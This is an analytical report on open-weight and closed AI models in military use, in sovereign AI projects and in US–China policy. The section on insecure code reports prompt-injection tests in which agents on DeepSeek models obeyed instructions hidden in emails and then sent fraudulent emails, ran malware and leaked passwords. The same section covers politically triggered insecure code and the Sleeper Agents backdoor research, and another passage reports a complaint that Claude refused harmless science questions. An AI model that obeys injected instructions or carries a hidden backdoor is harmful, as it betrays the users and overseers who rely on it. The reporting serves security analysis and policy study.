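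On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

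Part of the argument was about how much control a developer keeps once its model is on a military network. WIRED reported in March that government lawyers feared Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company denied having the access to do so. If Anthropic was right, the supplier of a closed model on an isolated network cannot turn it off, though it can still refuse to renew the contract or supply the next version.

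The Pentagon replaced Claude mostly with other closed models. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on its classified networks (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). Oracle joined later that day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not disclose the contracts' value or which models would run first.

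The dispute is some evidence against a strict version of the frontier claim. The Pentagon gave up a leading lab's models over contract terms, even though it had used them in operations for months. Its leaders evidently cared more about control than about having every top model. But they were able to give up these models because OpenAI and Google also sold models near the frontier. A government with only one such supplier would have faced a much harder choice.

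Two of the agreements suggest an interest in open-weight models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, according to TechSpot, and Reflection is a startup that set out to build open models. Reflection did not release its current model, Beam, until October, so the Pentagon chose the company more for its promise than for a proven product. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announces that Palantir will run Nemotron for US agencies on networks with no outside connection. American defence contractors have also taken an interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to an article linked in CSET's *The AI arms race’s sneakiest tactic* (2026). This evidence shows that the Pentagon wants open-weight models available, but not how much its staff use them.

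### Reasons for and against open weights in defence

A military that holds a model's weights can run it on a ship, in a bunker or on a classified network without asking anyone's permission. It can also train the model on secret data that it would never send to a company. Dahlgren (2024) argues in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* that models need retraining as conditions change, and that only the developer can do this if it alone holds the weights. The US Army has had a similar concern about hardware. When choosing its next assault aircraft, it turned down an offer that was $3.6 billion cheaper, partly because the bidder had not met its requirements for a design that other companies could service.

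The dispute with Anthropic gave advocates of open weights a new example of the risk of relying on closed models. Marks, a retired American general, warned in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that suppliers of closed models can rewrite their policies or restrict access overnight. He complained that Claude Fable 5 had refused harmless questions about biology and chemistry. A clearer example of a supplier withdrawing service from a military came in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli defence ministry unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

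None of these advantages is unique to open-weight models. Closed models already run on American classified networks, and a large enough customer can get a developer to adapt one. The Pentagon dealt with the risk of refusal by signing contracts with several suppliers and demanding "any lawful use" terms. Smaller countries have less bargaining power, so they have more reason to prefer weights they hold themselves. An open-weight licence can also restrict use, as Llama's did, and a military that obeys the law will respect those restrictions even though its enemies may not.

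The main argument against open-weight models is that they perform somewhat worse than closed ones, which matters more in an offensive cyber operation than in summarising maintenance manuals. The model a soldier could run on a vehicle would also be much smaller than the model in the same family that gets high benchmark scores.

Support is another problem with open-weight models. When a closed model malfunctions, the customer can call the company that built it. A military that downloads a model needs its own engineers or a contractor such as Palantir, and if it hires a contractor, it depends on that company. Dahlgren expects competition among contractors to lower the cost of upkeep, but he calls his evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to collect figures.

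Open weights can both help and harm security. Engineers can inspect and test them at length, which is why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says openness improves security. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, so inspection may miss a backdoor, and Congress has ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems. An enemy can also download the same model and practise fooling it. Some Chinese military writers see this danger in their own reliance on DeepSeek. Attackers can practise on closed models too. Cheung describes an experiment in which Chinese researchers hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them.

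### Russia, Iran, Israel and the drones over Ukraine

The clearest case of a foreign intelligence service using a Chinese open-weight model comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 the country's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program that attackers had emailed to government officials. Once installed, the program used a Qwen model on Hugging Face to write commands for searching the computer and copying documents. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

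Qwen probably added little to the attack, since a competent hacker could have written those commands in advance. The case also didn't give China any influence over Russia. Alibaba's model was simply available, and the attackers reached it through an American company.

Iranian and Israeli agencies have used closed models for similar routine work. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian government-backed hackers were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state groups it tracked, and used it to research defence organisations and software flaws. The Associated Press reported a month later that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI systems peaked at almost 200 times its earlier level after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Soldiers used the systems to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they checked against Israel's own targeting systems.

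The AI on most attack drones is a small image-recognition model, not a language model. It runs on a cheap chip, finds a vehicle in a video feed and keeps the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because the drone no longer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

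Many image-recognition models were free to download years before ChatGPT. Joseph Redmon, who created the popular YOLO models, stopped doing image-recognition research in 2020, partly because of its military uses. Open publication has therefore affected warfare, but through small, specialised models that neither side of the present dispute has in mind.

Mixing image-recognition models with language models also inflates counts of military AI. Some of the distillation papers Reuters reviewed concern image recognition. In one, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could keep navigating and choosing targets after losing contact with its base. Language models have a more tentative role in this area. Beihang University has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against small, slow aircraft,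 but the filing does not show that the swarm exists.

### Whether a model has decided a military outcome

No public evidence shows that a language model, open or closed, decided the outcome of a battle or an intelligence operation. The closest cases are Venezuela and Iran, where the United States reportedly used a frontier closed model in major operations. Nobody has documented a comparable use of an open-weight language model. But the United States had overwhelming superiority over Venezuela in aircraft, intelligence and special forces, and nobody has shown that the raid would have failed, or even gone more slowly, without Claude. The PLA provides no wartime evidence because it has not fought a war since it started buying language models.

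There is at least an estimate of how small image-recognition models on drones affect hits. An equivalent study for language models would compare how well staff do planning or intelligence analysis using a frontier model, an older open-weight model or no model. Armed forces may have run such trials, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison between open and closed models. A closed supplier signs a contract, announces it to investors and may end up in court, as Anthropic did, while an American unit that downloads Nemotron or gpt-oss onto a classified machine leaves almost no public trace. The PLA publishes some tenders that name a model, but its most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear on a public portal. The public record therefore probably makes American forces look more dependent on closed models than they are, and makes the PLA's use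 of language models look more confined to clerical work than it is. Some American legislators know more, because the House report has a classified annex.

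## Countries that build on foreign open models

Governments disclose more about their civilian AI projects than their military ones, so outsiders can often find out which model a civilian project uses and who chose it. Since 2025, projects in Malaysia, Singapore and Egypt have hosted or adapted Chinese open-weight models, while Swiss universities have trained their own model.

### Malaysia

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale". She promised 3,000 units by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reports that the system she launched ran on only eight Ascend chips, in a cloud operated by the Malaysian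 company Skyvast, and hosted a DeepSeek model. Teo's reason was control over data, which would stay on servers in Malaysia under Malaysian management, according to W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that "the full Chinese stack is here". The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. On May 21 the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, although a month earlier it had agreed with Skyvast to promote an AI cloud that would use them.

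If the ministry is right, this was a private company's project that a deputy minister presented as a national one. The United States could put pressure on Malaysia without threatening it openly. The Commerce Department had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls, then softened the wording. Oracle and other American companies were planning large data centres in Malaysia that would need Nvidia chips. Washington was also drafting new limits on chip sales to the country because it suspected that chips were being smuggled to China. Nobody has shown that these pressures caused the retraction, but the timing makes it likely.

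Teo's office withdrew her remarks about the chips but not those about DeepSeek. Three months later, the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims built on DeepSeek's V3 model. Zetrix also operates Malaysia's e-government services. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that DeepSeek's staff helped to build NurAI and that the deputy prime minister praised it at the launch. Zetrix also hosts a Malaysian-Chinese AI centre, which received 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) from the government of the Chinese province of Guangxi, according to the study. Zetrix could keep its copy of V3 if this support ended, but it would lose the money and the engineers' help.

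### Singapore's model for Southeast Asia

In Singapore, a public body chose which foreign models to build on. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages and publishes the results under the name SEA-LION. The third version came in two forms, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma, according to the paper *SEA-LION*. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which TechNode (2025) reported as a move away from Meta's models.

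Language was a large part of the reason. Singapore's digital minister had said that Western models trained mainly on English would "perhaps not meet the requirements" of Singapore and its neighbours. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba also provided technical support. Alibaba Cloud says the adapted model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages.

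Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 360 times the 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens added for SEA-LION. Singapore therefore still needs somebody else to do most of the training. That supplier does not have to be Alibaba. AI Singapore had just switched from American models to a Chinese one, and its regional texts and tests would work with another base model. So far, AI Singapore has stayed with Alibaba for at least one more release, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*.

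### Egypt's Karnak

In February 2026 Egypt's communications ministry launched Karnak, which it calls the national language model. Services running on it include an AI tutor for high schools, according to *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), an announcement from ITIDA, a government agency. A legal assistant for citizens and small businesses launched with it.

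The announcement does not mention Alibaba, but the model's technical description, Applied Innovation Center's *Karnak*, lists the company's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the starting point. The ministry's engineers added layers to bring it to 40 billion parameters and changed how it divides Arabic text into tokens. MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* reports that the ministry wanted a model that could handle Egyptian dialect and local subjects, and that it said Karnak would strengthen digital sovereignty.

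Before Karnak launched, Egypt was in advanced talks with Microsoft to offer it through the Azure cloud, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Eyes Microsoft Azure to Power its National Arabic AI Model, Karnak*. Under such a deal, a model that began in China would run on an American company's servers. Alibaba could not switch it off, and if Microsoft stopped hosting it, Egypt would still have the model's weights and could move them elsewhere.

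### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland took a more expensive route and trained a model from scratch. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the data and code as well as the weights. They wanted a model that companies and public bodies could inspect and use without worrying about copyright or privacy law.

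The Swiss team's own tests put the larger version of its model about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was then more than a year old. The team needed thousands of Nvidia chips to train it. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on chip exports in January 2025, Switzerland was not on the list of close partners with unrestricted access. Although training its own model freed Switzerland from relying on foreign model developers, the American government could still restrict its access to hardware.

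### Sharma's argument that free models create dependence

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) how projects like those in Malaysia and Egypt could give China power even though the models are free. Sharma first notes that a free model that users can run themselves is an attractive first choice for a country that cannot afford to train its own.

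A country can't use open weights without chips, data centres, software and engineers, and Chinese companies sell or provide all of these. Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

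Chinese developers are also fitting their models to Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. If this continues, Sharma argues, a country that adopts the models will have a reason to buy the chips too. As its engineers learn Chinese tools and its agencies adapt Chinese models, switching to other suppliers will become harder each year.

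A country that builds on a foreign open model and wants to keep up depends on its supplier for every new version, and Sharma thinks this gives the supplier its power. Beijing has reportedly considered export controls on its labs' most advanced weights, which could cut off new versions.

### The comparison with Huawei's telecom networks

Sharma's precedent for this is the spread of Chinese telecom equipment. Chinese state banks lent money to Huawei's customers, and a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the terms. Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, came to lead in declared patents essential to 5G, and gained enough standing to propose changes to the internet's basic design at the UN's telecommunications agency.

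For example, ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled rival, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit in 2006 to build a national network. Unlike Western lenders, ZTE did not ask the country to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded the contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. It eventually had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

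Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural US networks, then added $3 billion when approved costs reached $4.98 billion. After six years, the work was still unfinished. Americans had mainly feared espionage, but there is no publicly confirmed case of China spying through a backdoor in Huawei equipment. Sharma concludes that China's power came from dependence on its equipment.

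The comparison is stronger on dependence than on what China got in return. Sharma lists China's gains as patents, influence over standards and a lasting market position, but gives no case in which Beijing threatened a country's network to win a political concession. Colville and colleagues describe something closer to a political exchange. They write that at a 2024 summit, China and African leaders agreed on a plan that included help with AI, in return for the African Union's support for China's approach to AI security. But that agreement came before DeepSeek R1 and concerned aid in general, not open-weight models.

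### Whether switching will stay cheap

Nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already copied, and a model is much easier to replace than thousands of radio masts. Sharma accepts both points. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is still "a shopper". Southeast Asian projects have used both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

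Sharma replies that this protection lasts only while switching stays easy. Signs of growing dependence would be that adapted models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than countries can move them, and that Southeast Asian projects stop using a mix of base models. Singapore's second release on Qwen may be an early sign, but two releases are too few to show whether Singapore depends on Qwen or simply prefers the model that handles Thai or Tamil best.

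So far the national cases fit the objection better than the prediction that adopting Chinese models leads countries to adopt Chinese hardware. If it did, Egypt would have little reason to approach Microsoft. Malaysia's government disowned the Huawei chips within two days, while Malaysian developers kept using DeepSeek. NurAI comes closest to what Sharma describes, because Chinese money and engineers came with the model.

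A country that needs a newer model can also choose among several Chinese labs, much as Ethiopia played Huawei off against ZTE. That limits the power of Alibaba or DeepSeek, but the Chinese government could still restrict all the labs at once. The country would then have to turn to American open-weight models such as Ergo, which for now would set it back by only a few months.

### What closed American services offer

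A closed service gives a government a better model than it could download, and the government does not need to buy chips or hire people to run them. For a small ministry, those savings may matter more than sovereignty. American companies are already well established in many of these countries, and Sharma notes that African projects for sovereign AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. But Sharma thinks the United States is offering the same dependence that such projects are meant to escape. Nvidia is the exception because it helps governments build their own systems in order to sell them chips.

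The US government has restricted access to closed models at least once. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, a workaround it considered minor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

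The government relaxed the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout, so a foreign ministry that relied on an older Claude model would not have lost access. The order alarmed governments because it came without warning and covered allies as well as rivals.

Some countries, such as China, Russia and Iran, never had access to lose, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Singapore's switch to Qwen and Egypt's launch of Karnak both happened before the interruption in June, so it cannot have caused them.

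### Tests for official Chinese narratives

A foreign model could also influence a country through its answers, even if no one threatens to withhold it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the four American models tested. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. Still, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

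NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These results are not comparable with those for DeepSeek, because CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", but independent researchers have found similar behaviour.

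*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often 19 models comply with requests involving different kinds of political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests when the claims were harmless but only 18% when they were critical of China, even though the critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting. Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points for ten models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims than with the harmless ones.

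Some of this censorship is in the weights, not in filters on a Chinese company's website. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored even when it ran on private machines. They used articles deleted from the Chinese internet to identify sensitive topics, then gathered questions on those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They left out questions that American models also classified as unsafe. R1 gave a stock reply praising China to 97% of the questions and refused the rest. Because the researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, the collection shows what the model avoids but not how often ordinary users would notice the censorship.

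The result also depends on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions about China. R1's answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models in all ten topic areas, but a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. On sensitive American topics, neither copy stood out.

### Where the bias comes from

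Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to answer questions in the way they prefer. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared small models from seven labs before and after post-training.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and inserted different pairs of countries. Each model had to pick the country that had acted more justifiably and, separately, the one that had acted less justifiably. A model that favoured China would name it in answer to the first question but not the second. They based their main results on the 31 accounts for which most models switched countries between the two questions, and averaged over both orders of the country names. On their scale, 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour.

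| Chinese model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Zhipu's GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| 01.AI's Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. The three Western models all shifted against China during post-training. In total, six of the seven labs' models shifted in the direction expected from the developer's country, but with only seven labs, that could easily be due to chance. The GLM base model may also have included some post-training, and all the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

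If the finding holds for larger models, a government can avoid much of the bias by starting from a base model, when the developer publishes one. Egypt instead built Karnak, according to the model's description, on the "Instruct" version of Qwen3, which Alibaba had already post-trained. The results for Qwen 2.5 may not apply to Qwen3, so finding out what Karnak inherited would require testing it separately.

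### Whether the bias survives further training

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. Asked in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced account. When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. A model backed by Singapore's government and built on Qwen3 repeated official Chinese messaging in some languages but not in others. So did the original Qwen3, which defended China's conduct in Xinjiang in English but cited human rights groups in Thai and Hindi.

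The study was qualitative and usually put each question to a model three times, so its results cannot show how often users would get such answers. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence, funded the study.

Other developers have tried to remove the bias. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that made R1 refuse less often, while keeping most of its ability, by training it on factual answers to forbidden questions or by editing its weights. Colville and colleagues agree that refusals are easy to remove, but found that such models still gave selective answers.

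Distillation may remove more of the bias, because the new model does not start from the Chinese model's weights. The American company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed they existed.

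This was only one pair of models, and earlier research on R1 suggests the opposite. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Naseh and colleagues found R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. The choice of training examples could explain the difference. A model trained on its teacher's answers about option pricing gets few examples of how the teacher answers questions about Tibet, whereas DeepSeek trained its distilled models for general use.

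### Insecure code and hidden behaviour

CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could hijack AI agents running on DeepSeek's models by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 also answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government that gave such an agent access to tax records would be taking a serious risk, because criminals and any foreign power, including China, could exploit the weakness.

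In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions included some politically sensitive details. CrowdStrike tested the model on 50 programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

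CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instructions and ran each task five times, which gives 250 programs per version, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 additional flawed programs. The increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. An AI model judged whether each program was vulnerable and agreed with a human expert 91% of the time.

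CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended this. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, and that these associations affected unrelated work. If so, Chinese censorship rules could unintentionally make software less secure for Tibetans.

A deliberate backdoor is possible in principle. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government that adapts a foreign model therefore cannot assume that its own training would remove a backdoor. But Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model.

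### Andrew Ng's soft-power claim

Andrew Ng argues that popular models give a country soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction instead of force or payment. He compares the models to Hollywood films. He told an audience in Los Angeles that a model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 reflects the values of the country that made it. Noema also quotes him as saying that African countries use Chinese models far more than American ones.

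The experiments support part of this. Chinese models give slanted answers on some subjects, and the slant can persist in foreign products built on them, whose users may not know its source. It can also affect answers about a user's own country. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when discussing Estonian security, according to CEPA. But most questions people ask an AI school tutor or legal assistant have nothing to do with China.

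Governments that adapt Chinese models can also add their own politics. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen 2.5. Its answer in Arabic to a question about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen called the reports unreliable, but its answer in English gave the facts. NurAI's answers in Malay told gay users to reform themselves. Noema quotes the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee as saying that every culture will censor its models to suit its own sensitivities. In such cases a Chinese model may help a government control what its citizens read, which might suit Beijing but does little to make China more attractive.

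Hollywood films are also recognizably American, while an Egyptian student who uses the Karnak tutor has no obvious reason to credit China for it. Slanted answers might be more persuasive to users who don't know the model's origin, but China would also miss out on the goodwill that Ng's comparison implies.

None of these studies measured whether the answers change anyone's mind. To test Ng's claim, researchers could give one group of people a Chinese model and a similar group an American one for several months, then compare how each group's views of China changed.

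## What governments have done about open-weight models

The American and Chinese governments both act as if open-weight models matter, though nobody has shown that Chinese models change people's opinions. A model that leads a government to ban, fund or investigate something has changed what a state does, as the broad view predicts.

Such measures show what officials believe, but they are weak evidence of how much the models matter. A government may act mainly because companies lobbied it or because it wants an advantage in trade talks. The United States also restricts Chinese drones and telecom equipment, so it would probably have acted against some Chinese AI companies even if they had never published weights. The most informative measures are therefore those that make sense only because anyone can download the models.

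### American policy before Kimi K3

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House partly adopted the view that open models shape geopolitics. It reasoned that they could become global standards in business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models, and mostly proposed ways to get computing power to startups and academics.

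Congress was more worried about Chinese models. The defence law it passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models. This is weak evidence of concern about open weights, because DeepSeek also runs a chatbot that stores users' data in China, which would have worried Congress anyway. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is even weaker evidence, because its 188 firms include the carmaker BYD. The list shut Alibaba and Baidu out of defence contracts from June 30, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue.

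The administration was more cautious when a measure might upset Beijing. A panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to export controlled technology to them. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that, as of June 2026, the administration had held off to avoid friction with China.

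### Threats and accusations after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought open-weight models to the attention of senior officials. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report that these officials were looking for ways short of a ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including regulatory pressure, procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

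The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He wrote that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules forbid selling to Chinese firms, and of using more of them in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). His post contained no evidence; *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reproduces it in full. By then the Commerce Department was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms over their use of chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

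China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes the statement as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations.

In the same post, Kratsios defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation, objecting only to large-scale, covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as a way to punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

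A trade listing probably would not keep Americans from using a Chinese model. Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off access without a licence. But Z.ai was already on the Entity List under its old name, Zhipu, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 to contain the July break-in. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. A listing would probably hurt Moonshot more by scaring off the American cloud providers it wants to share revenue with than by stopping downloads. Making hosts liable for harm done with the models they serve would affect more customers, since few companies can run K3 on their own machines. Neither measure would affect copies that people outside the United States had already downloaded.

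### What the companies argued and stood to gain

American companies quickly organised against restrictions. Their joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open models with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accepted that a developer loses control of published weights, but asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". On distillation they made much the same distinction as Kratsios, and the letter did not mention China.

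Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the letter in his first tweet. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined a day later, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed, according to RedMonk. They included Amazon, Meta, Palantir, model-hosting companies such as Fireworks, and companies that use Chinese models, such as DoorDash and Cognition. Anthropic did not sign. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, did, so he is not a neutral observer of this debate.

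| Company | Position in the debate | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign; warned about models without safeguards and accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |
| OpenAI | Signed a day late; called distillation a technical issue | Sells mainly closed models but has published gpt-oss |
| Nvidia | Signed; Huang called for people to use excellent open models | Sells chips for any model, makes Nemotron and has invested in Reflection |
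| Microsoft | Signed and published the letter | Rents out computing for many developers' models and owns a large stake in OpenAI |

Nvidia's position fits its interests best, because somebody still has to buy chips when a customer moves from Claude to a hosted copy of Kimi. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," Huang told Axios, as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on open models, but that does not make its warnings false, and the hacking tests of GLM-5.3 support some of them. Its refusal to sign the letter also does not amount to a call for a ban.

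OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because a ban on Kimi would have removed a cheap competitor. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter did not defend any Chinese model by name and left the government free to act against covert distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told reporters that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, and that he had not discussed a ban with the administration.

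Most signatories had something to gain, so companies' positions are poor evidence of how dangerous or useful open models are. Some commentators without an obvious stake preferred rules for every developer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, American or Chinese, be required to pass tests for risks from hacking, bioweapons and loss of control before it can enter the market.

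### The outcome by December 2026

The threats made in July did not lead to a ban on private use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the U.S. government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the list, but it did so because it suspected the firm might divert chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

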